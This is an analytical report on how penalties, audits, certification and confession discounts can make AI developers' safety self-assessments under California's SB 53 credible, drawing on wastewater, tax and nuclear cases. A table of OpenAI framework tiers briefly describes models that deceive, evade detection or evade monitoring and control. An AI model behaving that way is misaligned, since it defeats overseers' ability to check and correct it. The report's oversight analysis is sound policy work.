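# Enforcement Backstops for Self-Assessment: What Makes Self-Judgment Credible, and What Exists for AI Developers

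## What self-assessment regimes are and what AI developers assess about themselves

In a self-assessment regime, the regulated party itself judges and reports whether it complies with the rules. Taxpayers calculate their own tax, factories measure their own pollution, and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models decide for themselves whether a new model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Such judgments are credible only if there is a backstop, something outside the self-assessor that penalizes false or careless judgments or exposes them. Other fields have used backstops for decades, but the first American state law aimed at the safety of the most advanced AI models, California's SB 53, took effect only on 1 January 2026.

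An American factory's discharge reporting has all the parts of a self-assessment regime. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory that pipes wastewater into a river needs a permit, which limits each pollutant and specifies where and how often to take samples and how to analyse them. GAO's *EPA Cannot Ensure the Accuracy of Self-Reported Compliance Monitoring Data* (1993), an inquiry by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the routine. The factory takes the samples, and its own staff or a commercial laboratory analyses them. The factory then sends the government a report, usually monthly or quarterly, listing the results beside the limits.

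The federal rule *Signatories to permit applications and reports* (eCFR) requires reports to be signed by a responsible corporate officer or someone that officer has authorised in writing, such as the plant manager. The signer certifies "under penalty of law" that the information is true, accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge. In most states, the state environmental agency receives the report and passes the figures to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA's database automatically compares them with the permit limits and supplies data to a public website. GAO's *EPA Needs to Better Assess and Disclose Quality of Compliance and Enforcement* (2021) put the number of facilities with active permits at about 335,000, of which about 60,000 had to monitor and report.

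The automatic comparison checks only what factories report, so it flags a factory that truthfully reports too much ammonia but misses one that watered down its sample.

### Why regulators rely on self-judgment, and how it fails

Regulators rely on self-reporting partly because inspections are expensive. EPA guidance recommends fully inspecting major facilities every two years and most others every five, so a major plant that reports monthly will file about 24 reports between inspections. GAO gave two other reasons in 1993. Collecting and reporting the data draws senior managers' attention to compliance, and the reports help regulators choose where to inspect.

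In AI the gap in knowledge is wider. A developer has the model and its test results before anyone else, and employs many of the people able to interpret them. The technology also changes faster than legislatures act. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that rules written too early may entrench methods that do not work, while waiting too long leaves the public exposed. Having developers apply their own standards and publish their evidence makes some information available now without locking in rules.

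Self-assessments go wrong in four ways: lies, omissions, honest optimism and quiet changes to the standard.

Lying is the plainest way for self-assessment to fail. In June 2026 the chief executive of a Texas laboratory and two other people admitted falsifying wastewater results, or helping to, over roughly three years, so that treatment plants appeared to stay within their limits. The Justice Department's *CEO among those guilty of falsifying wastewater test results* (2026) lists ammonia, E. coli and phosphorus among the altered readings. GAO catalogued older methods, including diluting a sample with tap water and "dry-labbing", or recording a result for a sample that nobody analysed. EPA officials told GAO that they thought falsification was rare, but they had little evidence for this, because inspectors in 21 of the 33 states that answered GAO's survey did not routinely review sampling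 procedures during basic inspections.

Outside checks can also be tampered with. The city of Nashville had placed its own sampling device at a waste-treatment company's plant, but in January 2023 two managers had employees move the hose into a bucket of cleaner water, according to the Justice Department's *Former Managers of Waste Pre-Treatment Facility Plead Guilty to Illegally Discharging Waste*.

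A self-assessment can mislead by omission even if every figure in it is true. A plant can take its samples at an hour when it is discharging less than usual. It can also avoid reporting altogether by operating without a permit. Thirteen states told GAO that they had searched for dischargers without permits and found more than 200 small ones, including one releasing toxic paint sludge and solvents. An AI developer could similarly publish a reassuring test and leave out a worrying one.

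Honest optimism is harder to deal with because the assessor believes the report. EPA's quality-assurance officials told GAO that the greatest cause of misleading results was the lack of plans for statistically representative sampling, which has nothing to do with fraud. When a measurement leaves room for judgment, the result tends to drift toward the answer the assessors prefer, and people at an AI company usually want to release the model.

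An AI developer writes its own standard, so it can quietly raise a threshold, drop a test or redefine a term and then truthfully say that it complies with the revised standard. A factory has little room to do this because the regulator writes its permit.

The distinction matters when choosing a backstop because a heavier fine may deter a liar but have no effect on an engineer who sincerely thinks the model is safe.

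### Safety frameworks and the claims developers make under them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out its thresholds, its tests and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI wrote it to satisfy regulators. It is the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that an older document, the Preparedness Framework, remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

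The framework sorts models into tiers for three kinds of risk. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help equivalent to public resources, or technical help with known attack methods | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
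| CBRN | Minimal advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Enables a novice with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Loss of control | Handles multi-step tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of detection | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

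OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. It has no tiers yet for a fourth risk, harmful manipulation.

A safety-threshold claim is a developer's statement that a model is above or below a defined level of dangerous capability, or that the safeguards required at that level are in place. The developer first describes the threshold in words, such as giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Measuring that directly would mean letting novices try to make a weapon, so OpenAI runs proxy evaluations, with scores fixed beforehand that indicate a model may have reached the threshold. It also uses other evidence, such as experts' attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour and, in some cases, costly tests by third parties. OpenAI then makes what its framework calls a "holistic judgment"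 on all the evidence. If the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, it may release the model, and it documents why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold. If the risk is too high, it does not release the model without further safeguards.

OpenAI treats a one-time test of what a model can do as a lower bound, since better prompting or tools may later draw out more. A low score alone therefore cannot show that a model is below a threshold, because that claim needs an upper bound. To address this, OpenAI adds safety margins, and it reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. This helps counter optimism, but OpenAI still decides how much doubt makes it "unable to rule out" a crossing, and its framework sets no numerical standard.

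OpenAI's claim is less constrained than the factory's discharge report. The factory compares a measured quantity with a limit that someone else set, whereas OpenAI sets the threshold, chooses the tests and judges the results itself. Its framework provides only that it "may" seek outside experts' views. SB 53 does not require a named officer to certify the result, as the plant manager must for the discharge report. There are some checks on changes to the framework. Material updates go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company, and OpenAI commits to publishing the changes and its justifications within 30 days.

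A developer's self-assessment usually combines claims about a model's capability, the adequacy of its safeguards and the developer's adherence to its own framework. For example, a company might announce that its model sits at Tier 2 for biological risk, that its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and that it reached both conclusions by following its framework. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A developer may follow its procedure exactly and still misjudge the model, or skip a promised test and be right about the danger by luck.

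Different evidence can refute a developer's claims about its model's capabilities, its safeguards, and its adherence to its own framework. An outsider with good access to the model can rerun the capability tests or devise better ones. Outsiders can test the safeguards by trying to break them, though a successful attack still leaves room to argue about what level of risk was acceptable. Adherence depends on what happened inside the company, including whether staff ran the test, when they ran it, and who saw the result. Testing the finished model reveals almost nothing about that, but internal records or a single well-placed employee might settle it quickly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and separately prohibits such statements about a developer's compliance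 with its own framework.

### "Trust but verify" and SB 53

The ideas behind the California law came from a group of experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom convened in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called their approach "trust but verify", meaning that policy should recognise that developers know their technology best and ensure that others can independently validate their claims.

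Much of the argument relies on two historical cases. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies publicly promoted doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that transparency is insufficient without independent verification, though they were careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies. The cases show that a firm can know about a danger and misreport it for decades, but not how likely an AI developer is to do so.

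SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its concern is catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a weapon. The fullest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. In outline, the California Legislature requires them to:

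- publish a safety framework and comply with it, review it yearly, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models in use inside the company, by default every three months;
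- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent;
- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous internal channel, and not retaliate against them for reporting dangers or violations.

The state's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, and nobody else can.

Singer and colleagues read SB 53 as empowering government bodies to check what companies claim. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, insiders' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text mostly supports this objection, since it sets up no inspection programme and requires a developer to describe its approach to using third-party assessors without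 requiring it to hire any.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of each developer's compliance with its own protocols, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no such requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* notes that SB 1047 had also included yearly independent audits. Singer and colleagues list a stronger system of evaluation and assessment among the things California still has to build, and note that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

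### Five backstops and a test for them

Five kinds of backstop could supply the missing verification or make up for its absence. False-statement penalties punish untrue statements, whether or not harm followed. Inspections and audits have a public official or private auditor examine the self-assessor's work. Whistleblowers are insiders who report wrongdoing to managers, an authority or the public. Civil liability lets people harmed by a model sue its developer for compensation. Market pressure comes from investors, customers and insurers who charge more or leave when they doubt a developer's claims.

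Each of these backstops can be judged by whether it raises the chance that somebody discovers and proves a false self-assessment (the detection probability, *p*), worsens the consequences for the assessor, or does both. A bigger fine worsens the consequences without changing *p*, while a surprise inspection raises *p* without changing the consequences. A lawsuit may do both, since it can force a company to hand over its records and can end in damages. The Texas defendants each faced up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, yet false results were still submitted for roughly three years, which suggests that the defendants thought *p* was rather low.

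## Calculating when honest reporting pays

A false report pays when the gain from it, G, exceeds the expected penalty, which is the detection probability p times the penalty F. Suppose a wastewater plant can save $40,000 by faking its results, the fine is $250,000, and its managers see a 10 percent chance that the state will catch them and prove it. The expected fine is 0.10 × $250,000 = $25,000, so faking leaves the plant $15,000 ahead on average. To remove the temptation, the state can raise the fine above $400,000 or the chance of proof above 16 percent.

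G is the extra amount the assessor gains by reporting falsely instead of honestly, not the whole value of the business. F is everything the assessor loses if the lie is discovered, including the fine, legal costs and lost customers.

### Trading detection against severity

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, treats offending as an ordinary economic choice. People offend if they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money for something else. Offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, on this account, and need not differ in their basic motives. The expected utility of an offence is

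p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms, and U measures how much satisfaction a given income brings. Somebody who is risk neutral treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 exactly like a certain loss of $100. For that person the expression shrinks to Y − pf, and we are back at the plant manager's sum.

If only the expected fine matters to offenders, a regulator can offset a lower chance of detection with a larger fine. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, compare a $4,000 fine imposed with 25 percent probability and a $10,000 fine imposed with 10 percent probability. Both have an expected value of $1,000, but the larger fine needs far less policing. Becker argued that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily. He thought this might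 explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with low odds of capture.

Judges have often believed that certainty of detection deters more than severity of punishment. In Becker's model, that is true only of offenders who like risk, because raising the chance of detection (p) and cutting the fine (f) by the same percentage leaves the average loss unchanged but reduces the risk. He cited estimates for seven American felonies that were consistent with this. Later economists found other reasons to avoid very large fines. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a paper on deterrence, lists several: some offenders fear risk, some have little money, some spend effort on evading capture, fines cost money to collect, and people expect a punishment to fit the offence.

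A designer also has to decide whether to base the penalty on the harm or the gain. Polinsky and Shavell's benchmark is the harm divided by p, so $1,000 of harm with a 25 percent chance of detection calls for a $4,000 fine. This deliberately allows any act whose gain exceeds its harm, which makes sense for a factory whose output is worth more than the damage from its smoke, but less sense for a lie. A developer that thinks an early release would do more good than harm can argue for it openly, so there is little reason to let it mislead in exchange for a fine. The penalty for a false report should therefore be at least G/p, and higher if harm divided by p is larger.

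### Hiding part of the truth

Unlike the plant manager, who either fakes the results or doesn't, a taxpayer can choose how much income to hide. Allingham and Sandmo built the standard model of that choice in 1972. *An Evasive Topic*, a review of theories of the hidden economy, starts from this model, in which a risk-averse taxpayer decides under uncertainty and maximises expected utility.

Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2007), in *Why do people pay taxes?*, set out the algebra. A taxpayer has income W, declares D of it, and pays tax at rate t. If the authority discovers the rest, the taxpayer owes the missing tax plus a penalty, which is λ times the missing tax. Leaving out any feeling of shame, the taxpayer ends up with

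- W − tD if nobody finds out;
- (1 − t)W − λt(W − D) if the authority does.

Suppose a taxpayer earns $100,000, the tax rate is 30 percent, and anyone caught evading pays the missing tax plus an equal penalty (λ = 1). A taxpayer who reports the full income keeps $70,000. One who declares only $80,000 keeps $76,000 if not caught and $64,000 if caught.

For each dollar of unpaid tax, the taxpayer therefore gains a dollar with probability 1 − p and loses λ dollars with probability p, for an expected return of 1 − p − pλ. With λ = 1, that return stays positive until p reaches 50 percent. Whenever the expected return is positive, the model implies that everyone should hide some income, much as an investor puts at least a little into a risky asset with a good average return. Risk aversion limits how much they hide.

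AI developers also face this graded choice, since they can omit a single test or put less effort into drawing out a dangerous capability. A developer may gain little from a small omission, but the omission is also hard to prove, so p shrinks along with G.

### What a confession should cost

So far the regulator has only raised the expected penalty for lying. It can also change the penalty for admitting a violation. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how much to fine a violator who confesses.

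1. A violator who stays silent expects to pay p × F.
2. If confessing costs r and spares the violator any inspection, a risk-neutral violator confesses when r is no greater than pF.
3. Anybody thinking of breaking the rule compares the gain with whichever is cheaper, r or pF.
4. If the regulator sets r equal to pF, or a dollar below it, the cheaper option costs practically what it did before. The same people break the rule as before, but now they confess.
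5. The regulator no longer has to inspect those who confess.

In Polinsky and Shavell's example, violators who stay silent face a $1,000 fine and a 10 percent chance (p) of being caught, so silence costs them $100 on average. Setting the fine for confessing at $99 makes confession cheaper and barely changes deterrence.

To see the saving, imagine 1,000 firms, of which 200 break a rule, and inspections that cost $500 each.

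| | No confessions | Confession costs $99 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that break the rule | 200 | 200 |
| Firms open to inspection | 1,000 | 800 |
| Inspections at p = 10% | 100 | 80 |
| Cost of inspections | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected fines and payments | $20,000 | $19,800 |

The regulator saves $10,000 and gives up $200. Violators who report pay $99 for certain instead of facing a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine. Those who dislike risk would pay a little more than $100 to avoid that chance, so the regulator could charge them more and they would still report.

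In the ideal scheme every violator confesses, so the 80 inspections find only innocent firms. The regulator still has to carry them out, because without them p would fall to zero and violators would stop confessing.

Kaplow and Shavell extended the scheme to offences of different severity. F is now the most that a liar can pay in total, and R is the charge for confessing to the worst offence. The regulator should inspect a firm that confesses to an offence with charge r at the rate (R − r)/(F − r). If F is $1,000 and R is $100, a firm that reports nothing wrong faces a 10 percent chance of inspection, a firm that confesses to a $50 offence faces about a 5 percent chance, and a firm that confesses to the worst offence faces none. The regulator should therefore inspect clean reports most often, which for AI developers means checking claims that a model is below a threshold more often than claims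 that it is above one.

Collecting confessions saves the regulator money only when pc exceeds (1 − p)d, where c is the cost of an inspection and d is the cost of processing a payment. With the figures in the table, that holds when processing costs less than about $56. Kaplow and Shavell also noted that confessions save nothing when enforcement consists of a police officer watching a road, because the officer has to be there anyway.

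Some violators will stay silent even when the fine for confessing is set well. A firm may underestimate p, may not know that a chemical it uses is on the regulated list, or may have good reason to think it won't be caught. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, studied violators with different chances of being caught and concluded that the best scheme does not draw confessions from everyone. Suppose half the violators face an 18 percent chance of detection and half face 2 percent, with a fine of $1,000. Reducing the fine to just under $180 for those who confess brings in the half who are easy to catch and still deters them. Getting the others to confess would require a fine below $20, which is too low to deter those who are easy to catch.

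Kaplow and Shavell suspected that real regulators often make the opposite mistake and offer too small a discount for self-reporting. When the chance of punishment is well below one, a modest discount leaves violators better off staying silent. Friehe (2006), in *Fairness and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, gives further reasons to encourage self-reporting. One, which Friehe credits to Innes, is that violators who confess also repair the damage, which matters when the harm is still spreading. Friehe adds that courts make mistakes, and that a society that dislikes seeing the guilty go free benefits from confessions even if they save no money on enforcement.

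### Effort spent on not being caught

The sums above assume the regulator sets p, but in practice the violator can lower it. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, added this to the theory and found two more advantages of rewarding confession: those who confess do not spend money on concealment, and the government can sometimes deter offences with less enforcement.

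Suppose that in the earlier example, with a $1,000 fine and a 10 percent chance of detection, a violator can halve that chance by spending $30 on concealment. Staying silent now costs $80, the $30 plus an expected fine of $50, so the violator would no longer confess and pay $99. If the regulator lowers that amount to $79, the violator confesses. The violator saves a dollar, the state collects $79 instead of an expected $50, and the $30 isn't spent on concealment.

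Concealment is also a problem for Becker's policy of rare but enormous fines, because a larger fine makes it worth spending more to avoid detection. Cutting the probability of detection, p, by five percentage points saves a violator $50 on average when the fine is $1,000 and $500 when it is $10,000.

An AI developer can conceal a worrying result with very little effort by keeping it out of writing or restricting it to a handful of people. Not running the test is even easier. A regulator that raises F without also requiring tests and records may mostly encourage developers to get better at concealment.

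### A release brought forward by four weeks

In this invented example, a developer's new model has crossed a safety threshold. If the developer reports this, it must spend four weeks adding safeguards before release. If it reports the model as below the threshold, it can release at once, and releasing four weeks earlier is worth G = $200 million to it. The example leaves out harm to anyone else.

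A $1 million fine, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, has no chance of changing this decision. Even if detection were certain, the developer would finish $199 million ahead. The penalty needed to make honesty pay depends on p:

| Detection probability | Smallest penalty that removes the gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million |
| 50% | $400 million |
| 25% | $800 million |
| 10% | $2 billion |
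| 1% | $20 billion |

These sums are large for most companies but not for a leading AI developer. Anthropic told investors that it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was profitable on an adjusted basis, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) cites a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that put its run-rate revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, at about $81 billion by 31 October. At that rate, a company takes in roughly $220 million a day, so it takes in $1 million in under seven minutes and $800 million in less than four days.

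The example's figure of $200 million for G seems modest to me for a major release, but the true figure could be higher or lower. Four weeks of sales at Anthropic's October rate come to about $6.2 billion, so the example assumes that the new model raises sales by around 3 percent while it is out early, before costs. Many customers would buy four weeks later anyway, which lowers G, but G could be much higher for a developer that loses customers to a rival during the wait. Run rates also go out of date quickly, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026) points to a warning in the same filing that growth may slow sharply.

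In the example, the developer loses money by reporting honestly because the report delays the release. A regulator can sometimes also encourage honesty by shortening that delay, for instance by approving standard safeguards in advance. If an honest report delayed the release by two weeks instead of four, and each week was worth the same, G would fall to $100 million. At p = 25 percent, the penalty needed would drop from $800 million to $400 million. This only helps if the safeguards are still in place when the model is released.

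Suppose the developer has already filed the false report and is considering confessing. With F at $800 million and p at 25 percent, Kaplow and Shavell's rule would have it pay just under $200 million if it confessed. If the regulator demanded the full $800 million, the developer would keep quiet. If the regulator forgave everything, developers could lie, gain the four weeks and then confess without paying anything. Kaplow and Shavell also recommend a large discount for a suspect who confesses when the police have little evidence and a small one when they have a lot. If a leak raised p to 60 percent, the right payment would rise to just under $480 million.

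### Penalties that are capped, unpayable or aimed at the wrong person

A capped penalty can be too low to deter a violation even when detection is certain. Under a cap of $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove 200 separate violations to cancel a gain of $200 million if detection were certain, and it would need penalties for 800 at p = 25 percent. Setting the penalty as a multiple of the gain avoids this problem, and the legislature does not have to guess the gain in advance. The multiple has to exceed 1/p, so at p = 25 percent the penalty must be more than four times the gain.

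A penalty also loses force when a firm cannot pay it. A start-up with $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, whatever the statute says, so at p = 25 percent the threat outweighs only gains below $25 million. Large developers can also struggle to pay. The $20 billion penalty needed at p = 1 percent exceeds Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and EconoTimes puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. A company with huge sales can have little cash to spare, so when p is very low, the only remedy left is to raise p.

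Limited assets are also a reason to punish the false statement without waiting for a disaster. Polinsky and Shavell describe a firm that keeps chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10 percent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. A penalty for using the tank needs to cost the owner only $1 million in expectation, which the owner may be able to pay, whereas a penalty after a rupture needs to be $10 million. A catastrophe caused by an AI model could do harm far exceeding its developer's assets. But punishing the act usually requires more inspection, because a substandard tank may be harder to notice than a ruptured one.

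Delay also weakens penalties. If the fine arrives three years after the false report and the firm discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the $800 million must rise to about $1.07 billion to have the same effect.

A company's managers decide what to report, and their gains and losses may be very different from the company's. An executive might stand to earn $3 million from a launch on schedule and expect to leave before the shareholders bear any fine. Polinsky and Shavell point out that fining the executive may achieve little, since the firm can agree to cover the fine. The firm also cannot always control its staff by threatening dismissal or lost pay, because an employee has only so much to lose. The firm cannot serve a manager's prison sentence, however, and Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the threat of prison can be worth its cost in such cases.

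The hardest problem for safety-threshold claims is mistaken punishment. Honest developers will sometimes call a model safe and turn out to be wrong, and a court may mistake the error for a lie. If q is the chance that an honest report is penalized anyway, lying adds only p − q to the risk, so a false report is profitable when G > (p − q) × F. This is Polinsky and Shavell's result on legal errors in slightly different notation. With p at 25 percent and q at 5 percent, the penalty in the AI example has to rise from $800 million to $1 billion. If courts could not tell lies from mistakes at all, q would equal p and no penalty, however large, would deter lying. A developer might also respond to a high q by reporting every model as above the threshold, which would protect the developer but give the regulator no useful information.

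So better evidence about what a developer knew is worth a good deal. It raises p and lowers q at the same time.

### Why so many taxpayers comply

Applied to taxes, the calculation predicts far more evasion than seems to occur. Dhami and al-Nowaihi collected realistic values for the audit probability (p), 1 to 3 percent, and the penalty (λ), 0.5 to 2 times the unpaid tax. With those values, the expected return on evasion, 1 − p − pλ, is between 91 and 98.5 percent. Everyone should therefore be hiding income, but the estimates they cite suggest that only about 30 percent of taxpayers evade.

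Risk aversion could reconcile the two only if it were implausibly strong. Economists measure it with a coefficient that normally lies between 1 and 5, but one attempt to fit the tax data needed a value of 70. Someone with a coefficient of just 30 would value an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 at $51,209.

Part of the explanation is that, for many people, the audit rate understates p, the chance of being caught. Employers withhold tax from wages before paying them, which leaves workers nothing to evade, and when a bank or employer reports a payment separately, the authority can spot a missing entry without an audit. If half of taxpayers have no opportunity to cheat, an average audit rate of 1.5 percent means 3 percent for the rest. Dhami and al-Nowaihi treat 5 percent as a likely ceiling. Even at that rate, with a penalty of twice the missing tax, evaders gain an average of 85 percent of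 the tax they evade. Third-party reporting accounts for much of the compliance among wage earners, but it doesn't explain why people who could hide income still report it.

Dhami and al-Nowaihi's own answer is prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people handle risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, in this case their lawful income after tax. They feel losses more sharply than gains of the same size, and they give small probabilities too much weight, so they treat a 2 percent chance of an audit as if it were higher. Using values from earlier experiments unrelated to tax, the two economists predicted levels of evasion close to the real ones. Their model also predicts that people evade more when tax rates rise, which is what most studies find. Under the usual assumptions, the standard theory implies that they evade less.

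The other common reply is based on norms. If being exposed as a cheat is shameful, F is larger than the fine. Dhami and al-Nowaihi added stigma to the standard model and found that it could not bring predicted evasion down to the observed level. Stigma did improve the fit when they combined it with prospect theory.

I would not count on any of this to keep an AI developer honest. Employers report their workers' wages to the government, but nobody outside an AI company routinely reports its test results. Individuals tend to overrate small risks, whereas a firm with a legal department can estimate p more coolly, though the executive who has to sign the report may still worry a lot about a 2 percent chance of prison. Norms may be strong among safety researchers, but those researchers don't always make the decision to release a model.

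Deterrence also depends on what people believe p to be, and their belief may lag behind the real value. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an authority that raises the chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent when offenders need at least a year to notice. The authority pays for the extra inspectors from the first day but may see little extra honesty in that year.

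## Writing a claim that can be proved false, and penalising it when it is

The detection probability p covers proving that a claim is false as well as discovering it, so the claim's wording affects p before any inspection. If a developer writes that its model scored 41 percent on a virology test on 3 May, an investigator can ask for the test log, but almost any log is consistent with a claim that its safeguards "remain appropriate".

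A legislator who wants checkable claims has to decide what each claim must assert, who must sign it, what the signer must review first, which kinds of error to punish, and how to record changes to the standard. American rules on company accounts, wastewater and nuclear reactors contain examples of these decisions.

### What the claim asserts, and who signs it

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to each certify every quarterly and annual report. Each must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact, leaves out nothing whose absence would make it misleading, and fairly presents the company's finances. They must also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls over reporting, confirm that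 they have evaluated them, and state that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by people with an important role in those controls.

Section 906 adds a shorter certificate backed by criminal penalties. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years.

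The statements about process matter more than they may seem to. A chief executive cannot check millions of transactions and can plausibly plead ignorance of a fake one, but it is much harder to plead ignorance of whether the company evaluated its controls. The wastewater certificate likewise has the plant manager confirm, before vouching for the figures, that they came from a system designed to have qualified people gather and evaluate the data, and that the manager asked the people responsible. Similarly, the head of an AI company cannot know first-hand that a model is unable to help a novice make a pathogen, but can know whether the promised tests took place and whether anyone reported a bad result.

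A senior signer has the power to delay a release and a personal reason to ask questions, but is further from the facts. Prosecutors ran into this problem when they charged Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, in 2003 over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. It was the first case against a chief executive under the certification rules. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but Scrushy argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and an Alabama jury acquitted him in 2005. Many listed companies now ask divisional managers to sign their own certificates, which the top officers rely on. An AI developer could have its head of testing sign for the results and an executive sign for the release decision.

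### Davis-Besse and the claims that prosecutors could prove

In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked operators of pressurised-water reactors about cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown in the spring. In letters and meetings that autumn, it argued that its earlier inspections had been good enough, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February 2002.

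In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the vessel's lid. The acid had gone through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure.

The company had described its past inspections as more complete than they were. Acid deposits had kept inspectors from seeing parts of the lid. The NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine in 2005. In January 2006 the subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC, and it agreed to pay a $23.7 million penalty and $4.3 million for community projects, a total of $28 million. In exchange, prosecutors deferred the criminal case. The shutdown lasted two years and reportedly cost the company roughly $600 million, far more than the penalties.

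The company had made two kinds of claim. It had forecast that the reactor could safely run for a few more weeks, which in a narrow sense came true, because the lining held. It had also described what inspectors saw in earlier years, and investigators could compare that account with the company's own videotapes and work records. The penalties were for that account. A safety-threshold claim also combines a judgment about danger with an account of the tests behind it, and the account will usually be much easier to prove false.

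However, nobody made that comparison until a near-disaster prompted it. The records already existed, and they would have raised p sooner if the NRC had asked to see them in 2001.

### Errors, lies and looking away

A company that operates a reactor must give the NRC information that is complete and accurate in all material respects, and the agency can penalise it even for an honest mistake. Individuals face NRC sanctions under a separate rule, which requires deliberate misconduct. A criminal conviction under the federal false-statements statute, which covers statements to any federal agency, requires a knowing and wilful falsehood.

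Proving that a person lied can be hard even with good records. In 2007 a jury convicted David Geisen, an engineering manager who had helped present Davis-Besse's case to the NRC, and acquitted a consultant tried alongside him. Two years later an NRC licensing board reviewed a ban on Geisen working in the industry, and a majority concluded that the agency's staff had not proved he knew the statements were false. The judge in the criminal trial had allowed the jury to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which may explain the different result.

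A duty to make inquiries reduces this problem. If the signer certifies that they asked the testing team about unfavourable results but never asked, the certificate is false whatever they knew about the model. The duty works only if records survive. Wastewater permits require factories to keep monitoring records for at least three years, and an AI rule would need a similar requirement for test logs, failed runs and the messages that reported them.

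### Whether certification changes what people report

The research on certification is mixed, and most of it cannot isolate the effect of the signature. Sarbanes-Oxley also tightened auditing and internal controls, and it was passed just after executives had watched Enron's managers fall. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies' use of accounting estimates to make their profits look better rose until 2002 and fell afterwards. But managers then did more to change the business itself to improve the figures, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An AI developer under a certification duty might likewise stop misreporting its tests and start choosing easier ones.

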